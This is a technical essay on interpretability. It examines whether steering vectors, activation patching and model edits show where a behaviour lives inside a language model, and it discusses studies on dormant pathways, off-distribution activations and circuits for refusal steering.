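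An unfitted vector can also fail because of how it was extracted. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seem impossible to steer until one slightly changes which tokens and layers supply the vector. A researcher who tried only the first choice of tokens and layers would have underestimated how well many sites can induce the behaviour.

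Both sides are right, but they are making different claims. Fitted edits give as much control at random heads as at the probed heads, so the probed heads are not special as control points. Those heads may still carry the model's ordinary signal, which the experiment replaces without testing. Wang and Veitch accept that an edit shows "localisation" in the trivial sense that editing there changes the behaviour, and they allow that there may be useful senses between this and uniqueness. But they see no useful sense in which a behaviour could be localised at a place that is only as good as a random alternative. Carrying the ordinary signal seems to be such a sense, as long as "as good" refers only to control by fitted edits.

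One result suggests that the probed heads differ from the rest. Fitted edits to these heads scored slightly higher than fitted edits to random heads on a multiple-choice measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers instead of having it write its own. The advantage was smaller than with mean-difference vectors. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, but they caution that the result is not rigorous evidence.

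The likelihood ratio for an induction depends on how the researcher obtained the vector. If she fitted it to the outcome, the appropriate denominator for a single head is about 0.21, and success is only weak evidence of what the head normally carries. If she took it from natural activity, the denominator may be much lower, but she has to measure it with vectors of the same kind. A failure at a random head also partly repeats the probe's result.

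### One vector, one sentence

An earlier experiment shows how much a fitted vector can do even at a constant strength. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tried to make the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters, 12 layers) produce a particular sentence, word for word, by adding a single vector. They initialised the vector randomly and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the target sentence as probable as possible, without changing the model's weights. Then they gave the model a start-of-text marker, added the vector and let the model generate text.

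This worked almost perfectly at layers 6 and 7 for sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. The match was scored with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and is 100 for a perfect match.

| Where they added the vector | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Token embeddings, before layer 1 | 34.0 | – |
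| Just before the output scores | 6.7 | – |

Adding a vector at layer 6 can make GPT-2 produce an exact sentence of 30 words. Few behaviours are more intricate, yet nobody would conclude that GPT-2 stores the sentence at layer 6, because the detail came from the vector. This is hard to reconcile with the specificity argument in its simple form. Subramani and colleagues calculate that the vector's 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes, while a text of 128 words takes about 896 bytes, so the vector has room for the whole text.

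Sequences of random tokens were harder to recover than sentences from books, and shuffled sentences fell in between. If the vector had simply stored the tokens, all three should have been equally easy to recover. Subramani and colleagues conclude that the vector makes use of what the model has learned about language. The vector apparently specifies which sentence to write, and the model uses its knowledge of English to produce it.

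The size of the vector also matters. The score dropped to 83 when the vector was limited to 384 dimensions, and to 43 with 192. A single head in Alpaca-7B has only 128 dimensions, but making answers more truthful takes far less information than dictating a sentence, so the success at single heads isn't surprising.

The experiment also showed that different vectors can have the same effect. Subramani and colleagues fitted eight vectors for each of 64 sentences, using a different random start for each vector. For 63 of the sentences, all eight reproduced the target perfectly. In a sample of 20 sentences, the eight vectors for one sentence were much closer to each other than to the vectors for other sentences, and their average also worked nearly perfectly. The successful vectors for a sentence therefore seem to come from one neighbourhood.

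### Where a fact is and where one can change it

A year later, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layer where a model seems to hold a fact, according to a measure separate from editing, is also the best layer at which to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. One prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with the answer "Spain".

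They used *causal tracing*, a form of denoising, to find where each fact was located. They added random noise to the name of the university so that the model no longer answered "Spain". Then they restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at one token and measured how much of the probability of "Spain" came back. They changed the fact with ROME, which makes a small fitted change to the weights of one MLP so that the model answers, say, "Sweden". Unlike activation addition, ROME alters the model permanently, but the same question about location applies.

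The correlation between how strongly a fact traced to layer 6 and how well an edit there rewrote it was slightly negative (−0.13), although it should be positive if edits work best where the fact is stored. The correlation was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is between the last layer and the others, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing the fact or strengthening it. Across those conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage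 points. It added the most when the task closely resembled tracing itself, in which the model had to answer "Spain" despite the noise.

The high success rate is perhaps more telling than the correlation, because it shows that ROME could rewrite facts at layers where tracing found little sign of them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates over five or ten others. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. In the terms used here, tracing identifies carriers and editing identifies control points, and in this model a layer's strength as a carrier barely predicted its strength as a control point.

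Wang and Veitch describe the study by Hase and colleagues as the closest to their own. The two studies have complementary weaknesses. Hase and colleagues independently measured where each fact was located, but their measure relied on denoising, which favours sites that pass on what earlier sites computed. Wang and Veitch needed no such measure, because they only had to show that random sites work just as well.

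### Different vectors with the same effect

Even at one site, the vector a researcher finds may be one of many that would have worked. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are *non-identifiable*, meaning that a model's behaviour isn't enough to determine which of many possible vectors is the "true" one.

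The core of the proof is short. For a small addition, the change in the output logits is approximately linear:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v .$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes when each coordinate of the activation changes. Suppose some vector $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Such vectors form the *null space* of $J$. Then

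$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Since $v_0$ can have any length, infinitely many vectors behave identically.

Suppose the formality vector is $v$ = (3, 0, 4), the logit for "Dear" rises with the sum of the first and third coordinates, and the logit for "hey" depends only on the second. Adding $v$ raises "Dear" by 7 and does not change "hey". Adding (1, 0, −1) changes neither logit, so $v$ + 4(1, 0, −1) = (7, 0, 0) has the same effect on both as $v$. The vectors $v$ and (7, 0, 0) point in different directions (their cosine similarity is 0.6), but observing these two logits cannot distinguish them.

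The argument is correct under its assumptions, but those may not hold. The linear approximation holds for small additions, while steering often uses large ones. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ has to be in the null space for every prompt. The null space may contain only the zero vector, because a model with 50,000 possible tokens and 4,000 coordinates has enough logits for every direction to affect at least one of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice only 57 of 4,096 directions matter much in one model and 139 of 2,048 in another. But they estimated these numbers from the activations, not from $J$. A push in a direction where activations seldom vary could still affect later layers.

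The paper's second argument changes the network's weights along with the vector, much as one can rotate the whole residual stream and every matrix that uses it. This shows that two different networks can behave alike, but it doesn't give two equivalent vectors for a single network.

However, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) cites a proof by Park and colleagues that, if a model's internal states match the odds of a concept in a particular way, all directions that raise the concept's probability are parallel. A middle layer of a real model may not meet that condition, and it may not have a large null space either, so experiments are needed to determine which result applies.

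If the null-space argument does apply, it does little to weaken claims about sites. The vectors (3, 0, 4) and (7, 0, 0) are each the sum of (3.5, 0, 3.5) and a part that has no effect, so they act on the later layers in the same way. The argument weakens claims about directions more. A researcher who says that (3, 0, 4) *is* the formality direction may be including a component that differs between formal and casual texts but that the rest of the network never uses.

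### Checking the experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether other directions could induce the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using vectors for formality, politeness and humour. They computed each vector $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts, then compared texts written with $v$ to texts written with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random vector perpendicular to $v$. They scored each text by counting words and stylistic features typical of the trait. The average difference between the two conditions was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, below the 0.2 they had set as the limit for a negligible difference.

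This is weaker evidence than it appears, because $v + v_\perp$ still contains all of $v$. If $v$ makes a model formal, $v$ plus random noise will probably make it formal too, whether or not the noise is in the null space. A better test would compare two vectors that have little in common.

Venkatesh and Kurapath ran a similar test by adding $v_\perp$ alone. The resulting scores were between 95.6% and 101.5% of those from adding $v$. They take this to mean that perpendicular vectors are as effective as the original. But if $v_\perp$ has no effect on the output, as the null-space theory holds, adding it alone should leave the text, and therefore its formality score, the same as without steering.

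The result fits the theory only if $v$ had no effect either. Suppose the model's texts score 0.60 for formality without steering. If $v$ does nothing, they also score 0.60 with $v$, with $v_\perp$ and with both, so every comparison between steered texts shows perfect equivalence. This equivalence is interesting only if each vector has an effect compared with no steering, but the reported percentages and effect sizes all compare one steered condition with another. If $v$ did have an effect, the result would imply that almost any random vector makes a model more formal, polite or funny. That would be a remarkable finding and would contradict the claim that most directions don't matter. It seems more likely that the word-counting score barely responds to steering.

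In a more direct test, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the logits moved when they added $v_\perp$ to $v$, and divided this by how far the logits moved when they replaced $v$ with a random vector of the same length. A null-space vector would give a ratio of zero. The six ratios ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, averaging 0.70. Venkatesh and Kurapath count this as support because the ratios were all below 1. But adding $v_\perp$ is a smaller change than replacing $v$. If $v$, $v_\perp$ and the random vector all have length 1 and are roughly perpendicular, adding $v_\perp$ moves the activation by 1, while replacing $v$ moves it by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A model equally sensitive to all directions, with no null space, would therefore give a ratio of about 1/1.41, or 0.71.

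The equivalence also weakened in a later test with new topics, genres and safety-related prompts. Differences between $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, so all 24 conditions exceeded the paper's own 0.2 limit for a negligible difference. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe these effects as mostly small, which is fair by the usual conventions.

The experiments therefore don't establish either that these models have large sets of interchangeable steering vectors or that their steering vectors are unique. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of the same work, lists extra assumptions that would make a vector recoverable, for example that only a few underlying factors are active at once or that the vector is consistent across layers.

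### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Researchers can also test whether a direction is the right one by comparing it with an independent account of the model's concepts, such as one from a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network is trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a very large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a steering vector for "cake" works because it contains the model's representation of cake, the feature labelled "cake" should be among the vector's largest components.

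Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, ran this test on 950 concepts with four ways of making steering vectors, at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. For each vector, Shukla checked whether the concept's own feature was among the 20 largest. This happened for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four out of 950, in any of the 20 combinations of method and layer, and no combination did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed directly from activations did seem to line up with features, but mainly with those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most but were nearly perpendicular to their concepts' features.

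That last result resembles what Wang and Veitch found for sites. Their fitted edits worked at heads whose activity barely distinguished true from false answers, and Shukla's fitted vectors work along directions that barely overlap with the concept's feature. In both cases, optimising for the behaviour gave good control but did not lead to the site or direction where a separate method had located the concept.

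But the separate method may be the one at fault. Many of the concepts come from a benchmark called AxBench, and *AxBench* itself reports that sparse autoencoders are not competitive with other methods, either at steering a model or at detecting whether a concept is present in a text. At detection, difference in means was among the best methods. If a mean-difference vector tracks a concept better than the feature with that concept's label does, a mismatch between them is as much a reason to doubt the feature as the vector. (*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's verdict and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.)

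Labels are a further weakness. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) looked for features in GPT-2 small that matched 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a match, even at a lenient cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matching features had no causal effect when tested. The AxBench concepts should be easier to match because they were drawn from a sparse autoencoder, as *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) notes. But a label summarises the texts that activate a feature, and a feature that activates when the model reads about cake may not make the model write about cake.

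Shukla's test therefore gives good reason not to infer from successful steering that a vector contains the feature named after the concept. But it can't show that the vector doesn't use the model's own representation of the concept, because that representation may be spread over many features or missing from the dictionary.

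## Does an added direction drive the network's ordinary mechanism?

Suppose adding a vector at layer 12 makes a model write formally. The later layers may have responded just as they do to a formal prompt, or the vector may have reached the output through a *dormant pathway*, a route that ordinary inputs leave inactive but an intervention can switch on. The text could look identical in both cases, but if the vector acted through a dormant pathway, we learn little from the text about how the model normally produces formal writing.

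Much of the evidence on this question comes from patching along a direction, which resembles activation addition except that the two inputs, rather than the researcher, determine how much to add.

### A unit that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. Given a number $x$, the network sets the units to $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes

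$$\text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so the output equals the input. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 has a strong effect on the output but is 0 for every input. Unit 3 does all the work.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in activity from a run on 3, which gives (3, 0, 3). If she patches only unit 3, the activation becomes (1, 0, 3) and the output rises from 1 to 3, as expected. She could instead patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve unit 3.

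1. The amount along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the run on 1 and $3/\sqrt{2}$ in the run on 3, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$.
2. Patching therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$ = (1, 1, 0), and the activation becomes (2, 1, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

Judging by the output, $v$ carries the input as well as unit 3 does, but patching along $v$ works by setting unit 2 to 1, a value it has on no input. Patching unit 1 alone would change nothing, because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching unit 2 alone would replace 0 with 0. Patching along the diagonal direction converts half of the difference in unit 1 into activity in unit 2.

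Makelov and colleagues call unit 1 *causally disconnected* and unit 2 *dormant*. Activation addition doesn't need a disconnected unit, because the researcher supplies the activity. Adding 1 to unit 2 raises the output by 2 for any input.

### A learned direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence ending "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name mover heads in later layers use it to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups, but earlier work had found no significant contribution from it.

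The team searched that MLP with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method that trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They patched between sentences that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, and tried to make the model output the wrong name. The score is the average percentage fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A fall of 100% makes the two logits equal, and a larger fall makes the wrong name's logit higher.

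| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| That direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% |

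Copying only the MLP's activity along the learned direction nearly halved the model's preference for "Mary", but copying all of the MLP's activity slightly strengthened it. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect the rest of the network. As the rows below show, removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, even though that component, which corresponds to unit 1, has no effect by itself.

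Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the team tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. However, patching along the original direction mostly shifted the model's confidence, and made it pick the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts.

In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction kept most of its effect without its unread part, and patching the whole activation also worked. The heads that produce the name-order signal write along the learned direction, which is also similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78). Makelov and colleagues conclude that the learned direction is faithful to the model's computation. They recommend searching in the residual stream because anything earlier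 components contribute at that position has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The activity of such an MLP will usually differ between the two kinds of prompt, because its input does, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. So a diagonal can usually combine a direction along which the activity differs with one that affects the output. The same reasoning may explain why ROME could rewrite facts at layers where Hase and colleagues found little sign that the facts were stored. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's weight changes with an edit along one direction in the MLP. The edit almost completely stopped working without its disconnected part.

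### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an *interpretability illusion*, though they admit that it is hard to define the true explanation an illusion departs from. The MLP might instead contain two real signals about name order that cancel on every ordinary prompt, and patching along one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect didn't depend on the MLP's trained weights, and partly because the same argument would apply to every MLP between the two groups of heads. It would be surprising if all of them took part in the task.

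Another difficulty is that whether a direction looks like a suspicious mixture depends on the choice of axes. In the three-unit network, the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1) are mutually perpendicular, so they describe its activity as completely as the three units do. On these axes, (1, 1, 0) carries the input, (1, −1, 2) is disconnected and (1, −1, −1) is dormant. Unit 3 is now the suspicious mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues reply that, in a real transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix the activity of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They would rather keep heads and MLPs separate, since these seem to do different jobs.

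Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. As quoted in Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), they read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Their reply has some merit, since Unit 2's connection to the output is a real property of the network, and the network might use it on some unusual input.

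This disagreement matters less for localisation, because a structure that stays latent on ordinary inputs is not a carrier. Whether one calls the 46.7% an illusion or a discovery, the −8% is good evidence that the MLP's ordinary activity doesn't make the model choose "Mary". The learned direction shows that the MLP is a control point.

### Activations the network never produces

Switching on a dormant pathway requires an *off-distribution activation*, one unlike any that ordinary inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily interventions create them. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that all the natural ones, including (5, 0) and (0, 5), lie within a circle of radius 5 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (5, 0) into (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about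 7.1 from the origin and so outside the circle. No real input produces this activation, even though each of its coordinates came from one. Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural activations form a convex region, copying coordinates between them is guaranteed to stay inside it only when the region is a box aligned with the axes.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching with a variant of DAS. They measured the gap between edited and natural activations using the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into the other. Edited activations were further from natural ones than natural activations were from each other. They stress that this gap does not by itself invalidate any of the methods.

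Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. It is *harmless* to many claims if later layers don't respond to what is unnatural about it. For example, adding the steering vector pushed the work email past the formal average, but the excess makes no difference if later layers respond only to whether the amount along $r$ is positive. An unnatural activation is *pernicious* if it switches on a hidden pathway.

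Grant and colleagues' example with a difference-in-means vector is the closest one here to ordinary steering. An activation of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold. The network assigns a text to one class, here called formal, if the three outputs sum to more than 0, and otherwise to another, here called casual. The vector, computed from two texts of each class, is $v$ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

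| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal text A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Formal text B, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Casual text C, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual text D, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C plus $v$, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D plus $v$, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding $v$ at the same site and strength makes the network answer "formal" for both casual texts, C and D. For D, the change goes through unit 1, which formal text A also uses, but for C it goes through unit 3, which is inactive on all four texts when $v$ is not added. The answer is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the addition used a unit that is ordinarily active.

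To check that the unnatural activation caused the change, Grant and colleagues move the edited version of C to the nearest point that lies between the two formal activations. It then no longer counts as formal. But this check would also remove the effect of the edit to D, which used only an ordinary unit. The edited version of D would move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the average formal activation. In this network, even that average has a sum of 0.

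A dormant pathway can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that unit 3 also contributes to a third class, as does a signal from the context. When the context signal is 0, the edited version of C is classified as formal, with no apparent side effect. When the signal is 0.8, the unedited text is still classified as casual, but the edited text falls into the third class, so a researcher who tested only with the signal at 0 would miss the side effect.

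Off-distribution activations aren't always the reason an edit works. When Grant and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment with a mild penalty for unnatural activations, the edited activations moved closer to the natural ones with no loss of accuracy. They caution that bringing the two closer makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Comparing a part with the whole

The most informative result in the GPT-2 experiment was the −8% from patching the whole MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this comparison as a general baseline for learned patches. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect can't be a product of optimisation. It also copies every part that a method like DAS might learn to copy. If patching a learned part changes the output more than patching the whole state does, the extra effect needs an explanation.

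At some sites the reference is known exactly. Copying every position of one layer from the other run, or the final activation from which the model computes its scores, reproduces that run's output, so the effect equals the *total effect*, the change from replacing the entire input. At most other sites the reference has to be measured, and it is an imperfect standard of normality because patching can leave a new state at one position among old states elsewhere. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole state at only the adjective and verb of a film review had about 120% of the total effect at two layers.

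The core of their argument is that the effects of perpendicular parts add up. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let $w$ be the gradient, which records how much the output score changes with each coordinate. Patching along a direction $d$ of length one adds $d\,(d \cdot \Delta)$ to the activation. For small changes, the effect is approximately

$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

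For a complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, these effects sum to

$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta,$$

which is the effect of patching the whole state. This is just the dot product of $w$ and $\Delta$, worked out along different axes. So one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output back.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so $\Delta$ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both coordinates, so $w$ = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ is about (0.92, 0.38), and patching along it has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92, or about 1.21. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21, so the two effects sum to 1. Patching along the halfway direction has a larger effect than whole-state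 patching because it also moves the activation by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ. The dormant pathway appears again if the output depends only on the second coordinate, with $w$ = (0, 1). Whole-state patching would then have no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5.

How far a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. When one pair of directions describes all the inputs, the largest possible ratio is

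$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the final activation, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the natural difference there lies in directions that the output scores don't depend on, and a tilted direction can exploit this.

### Changing only the objective

The network sets the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction's effect falls. DAS usually trains with *cross-entropy*, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error whose target is the total effect, so that overshooting is penalised. They kept everything else the same, including the random starting directions, and used 90 tasks and 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters.

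At the final activation, directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. Directions trained with squared error differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. Testing on new inputs doesn't solve the problem, because an overshoot that all inputs share carries over to the new ones. In the "John gave a drink to" task, directions trained with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect on new templates in all 13 models where this test was possible.

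Earlier in the network, cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of position and layer mapped in six smaller models. At 4,300 of the sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total effect.

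At these earlier sites, directions trained with a squared error on the *total* effect still exceeded the effect of whole-state patching by about as much as those trained with cross-entropy, even though squared error penalises overshoot. This happened because each site normally contributes only part of the total. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the excess largely disappeared, as one would expect from training a direction to match that value. The size of a learned effect therefore mostly reflects the target set by the training objective.

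Much of the excess came from changes in the attention weights. In one film review, whole-state patching at the word "cherished" in layer 10 shifted the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while the learned direction shifted it by 0.86. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their original values, the learned direction shifted the answer by only 0.09, so it had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to that word. Across all sites, freezing the weights removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

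These findings affect how to read published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 syntactic tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects, and DAS typically scores two to three times as high on it as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the gap to excess rather than better localisation.

However, a larger effect than whole-state patching isn't a reliable sign of an illusion. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as whole-state patching. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself at that site, but not whether the network uses that direction.

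### What carries over to activation addition

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied learned patches, not activation addition, and they say that their numbers don't apply to steering. Some of their reasoning does.

For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ changes the output score by about $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, so doubling $\alpha$ roughly doubles the effect. We can make $\alpha$ as large as we like, whereas a patch along a direction can't move an activation further than the natural difference $\Delta$. A large effect from addition is therefore even weaker evidence about the site than a large effect from a patch. We can still compare the effect of addition with that of patching the whole state. If copying the whole of layer 12 at one position from a formal run into a casual run barely changes the output, but adding a vector there makes the output thoroughly formal, the vector has supplied something that the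 site doesn't ordinarily pass on.

The source of the vector also matters. A difference-in-means vector is the average of $\Delta$ over pairs of inputs. If $w$ is similar for all inputs, adding this vector with $\alpha = 1$ has about the same average effect as whole-state patching, and the vector has not been trained to align with $w$. Similarly, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of patching along an untrained difference in means added up to 0.88 of those from whole-state patching.

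A vector trained to produce an effect is more likely to be tilted. In the three-unit network, the difference between the runs on inputs 3 and 1 is (2, 0, 2). Adding it to the run on input 1 raises the output by 2, entirely through unit 3. But the shortest vector that raises the output by 2 is (0, 0.8, 0.4), and 1.6 of that increase comes through the silent unit. Training that favours large effects from short vectors will tend to find this vector. This would help explain why Wang and Veitch's fitted edits worked at heads that showed no sign of the relevant information.

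None of this makes a difference-in-means direction safe. The calculation assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, and thresholds break that assumption, as in text C. Researchers also usually set $\alpha$ above 1, and a larger strength can push one signal far enough to replace a missing one, as in the AND circuit.

### The route a steering vector takes

Researchers can also trace which connections in a network carry a steering vector's effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for vectors that control refusal in three chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same text with and without the vector and, wherever the two runs favoured different next tokens, estimated how much of the difference each connection between components transmitted. About 8–11% of the connections after the steering layer were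 enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the other connections alone recovered almost none.

In two of the models, a difference-in-means vector was compared with two vectors trained by gradient descent, each with a different objective. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet the circuits that transmitted their effects shared about 90% or more of their connections, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. Each vector also kept most of its effect when only another vector's circuit could transmit it, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

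This counts against the idea that each trained vector works through its own separate pathway. If the trained vectors worked through a dormant pathway, the untrained one probably did too. However, Cheng and colleagues added all the vectors at the same layer, so all of them could act through the same later components. They also tested only one layer per model, and only refusal.

They also froze parts of the network in their unsteered state while the vector was active. Freezing all the attention weights reduced the steering effect by only 8.83%, averaged over the three models and two sets of prompts, with individual reductions of 3% to 15%. Freezing the values, which are what the heads take from each position, reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore changed what the heads passed on much more than where they attended. Some of the heads' outputs were intelligible. In Gemma 2 2B, a head in layer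 16 converted all three vectors into outputs close to words like "forbidding", though the researchers selected their examples from each head's 20 highest-ranked words.

In this respect, refusal steering resembles whole-state patching, which lost 10% of its effect when Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights. It looks much less like the excess from learned patches, which lost 58%. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and measures all differ. A dormant pathway can also bypass the attention weights. One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's learned directions had 0.49 of the total effect at the last word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", where whole-state patching had no measurable effect. Freezing the attention weights reduced the direction's effect only to 0.43.

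Cheng and colleagues compared steered runs with unsteered runs, and steering vectors with one another, but they did not compare the steering circuit with the circuit that makes an unsteered model refuse harmful prompts. Their results would fit either possibility: steering could use that circuit, or all three vectors could share a pathway that is inactive during ordinary refusals. To decide between these, a researcher would have to trace ordinary refusals in the same way, using pairs of natural prompts, and test whether the resulting circuit also transmits the vectors' effect.

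## What happens when both interventions are tried on the same target?

A researcher who adds a vector at a site and also ablates that site can get one of four outcomes, since each test can succeed or fail. The table shows which sense of localisation each outcome supports for the inputs she tested.

| | Ablation abolishes the behaviour | Ablation leaves it intact |
|---|---|---|
| Addition produces it | Control point and required component | Control point, but not a required component |
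| Addition doesn't produce it | Required component, and so also a control point | None of the four senses |

The two interventions can give different results without contradiction. At normal signal strengths, ablating one input to an AND circuit removes the behaviour, but adding that input alone doesn't produce it (bottom-left cell). Adding any one input to an OR circuit produces the behaviour, but ablating that input doesn't remove it if another is active (top-right). A site can also matter when adding its signal doesn't produce the behaviour and ablating it doesn't remove it (bottom-right). For example, if a circuit needs two of three signals, adding one alone isn't enough, and ablating one when all three are present leaves the two it needs.

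No cell supports the claim that the site is unique, because that would require tests at other sites. The top-left cell doesn't establish that the site is a carrier either. For example, the head that tracks who is addressing whom gives the same output for formal and casual letters, but ablating it may still stop the model from writing formally. Adding a formality vector to its output may make the model write formally, because the vector enters the residual stream whichever head the researcher adds it to. Both tests then succeed, even though the ablation removed information about who is addressing whom and the addition supplied a formality signal. The two results support each other much better if the added vector comes from the site's own activity.

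### Adding a task

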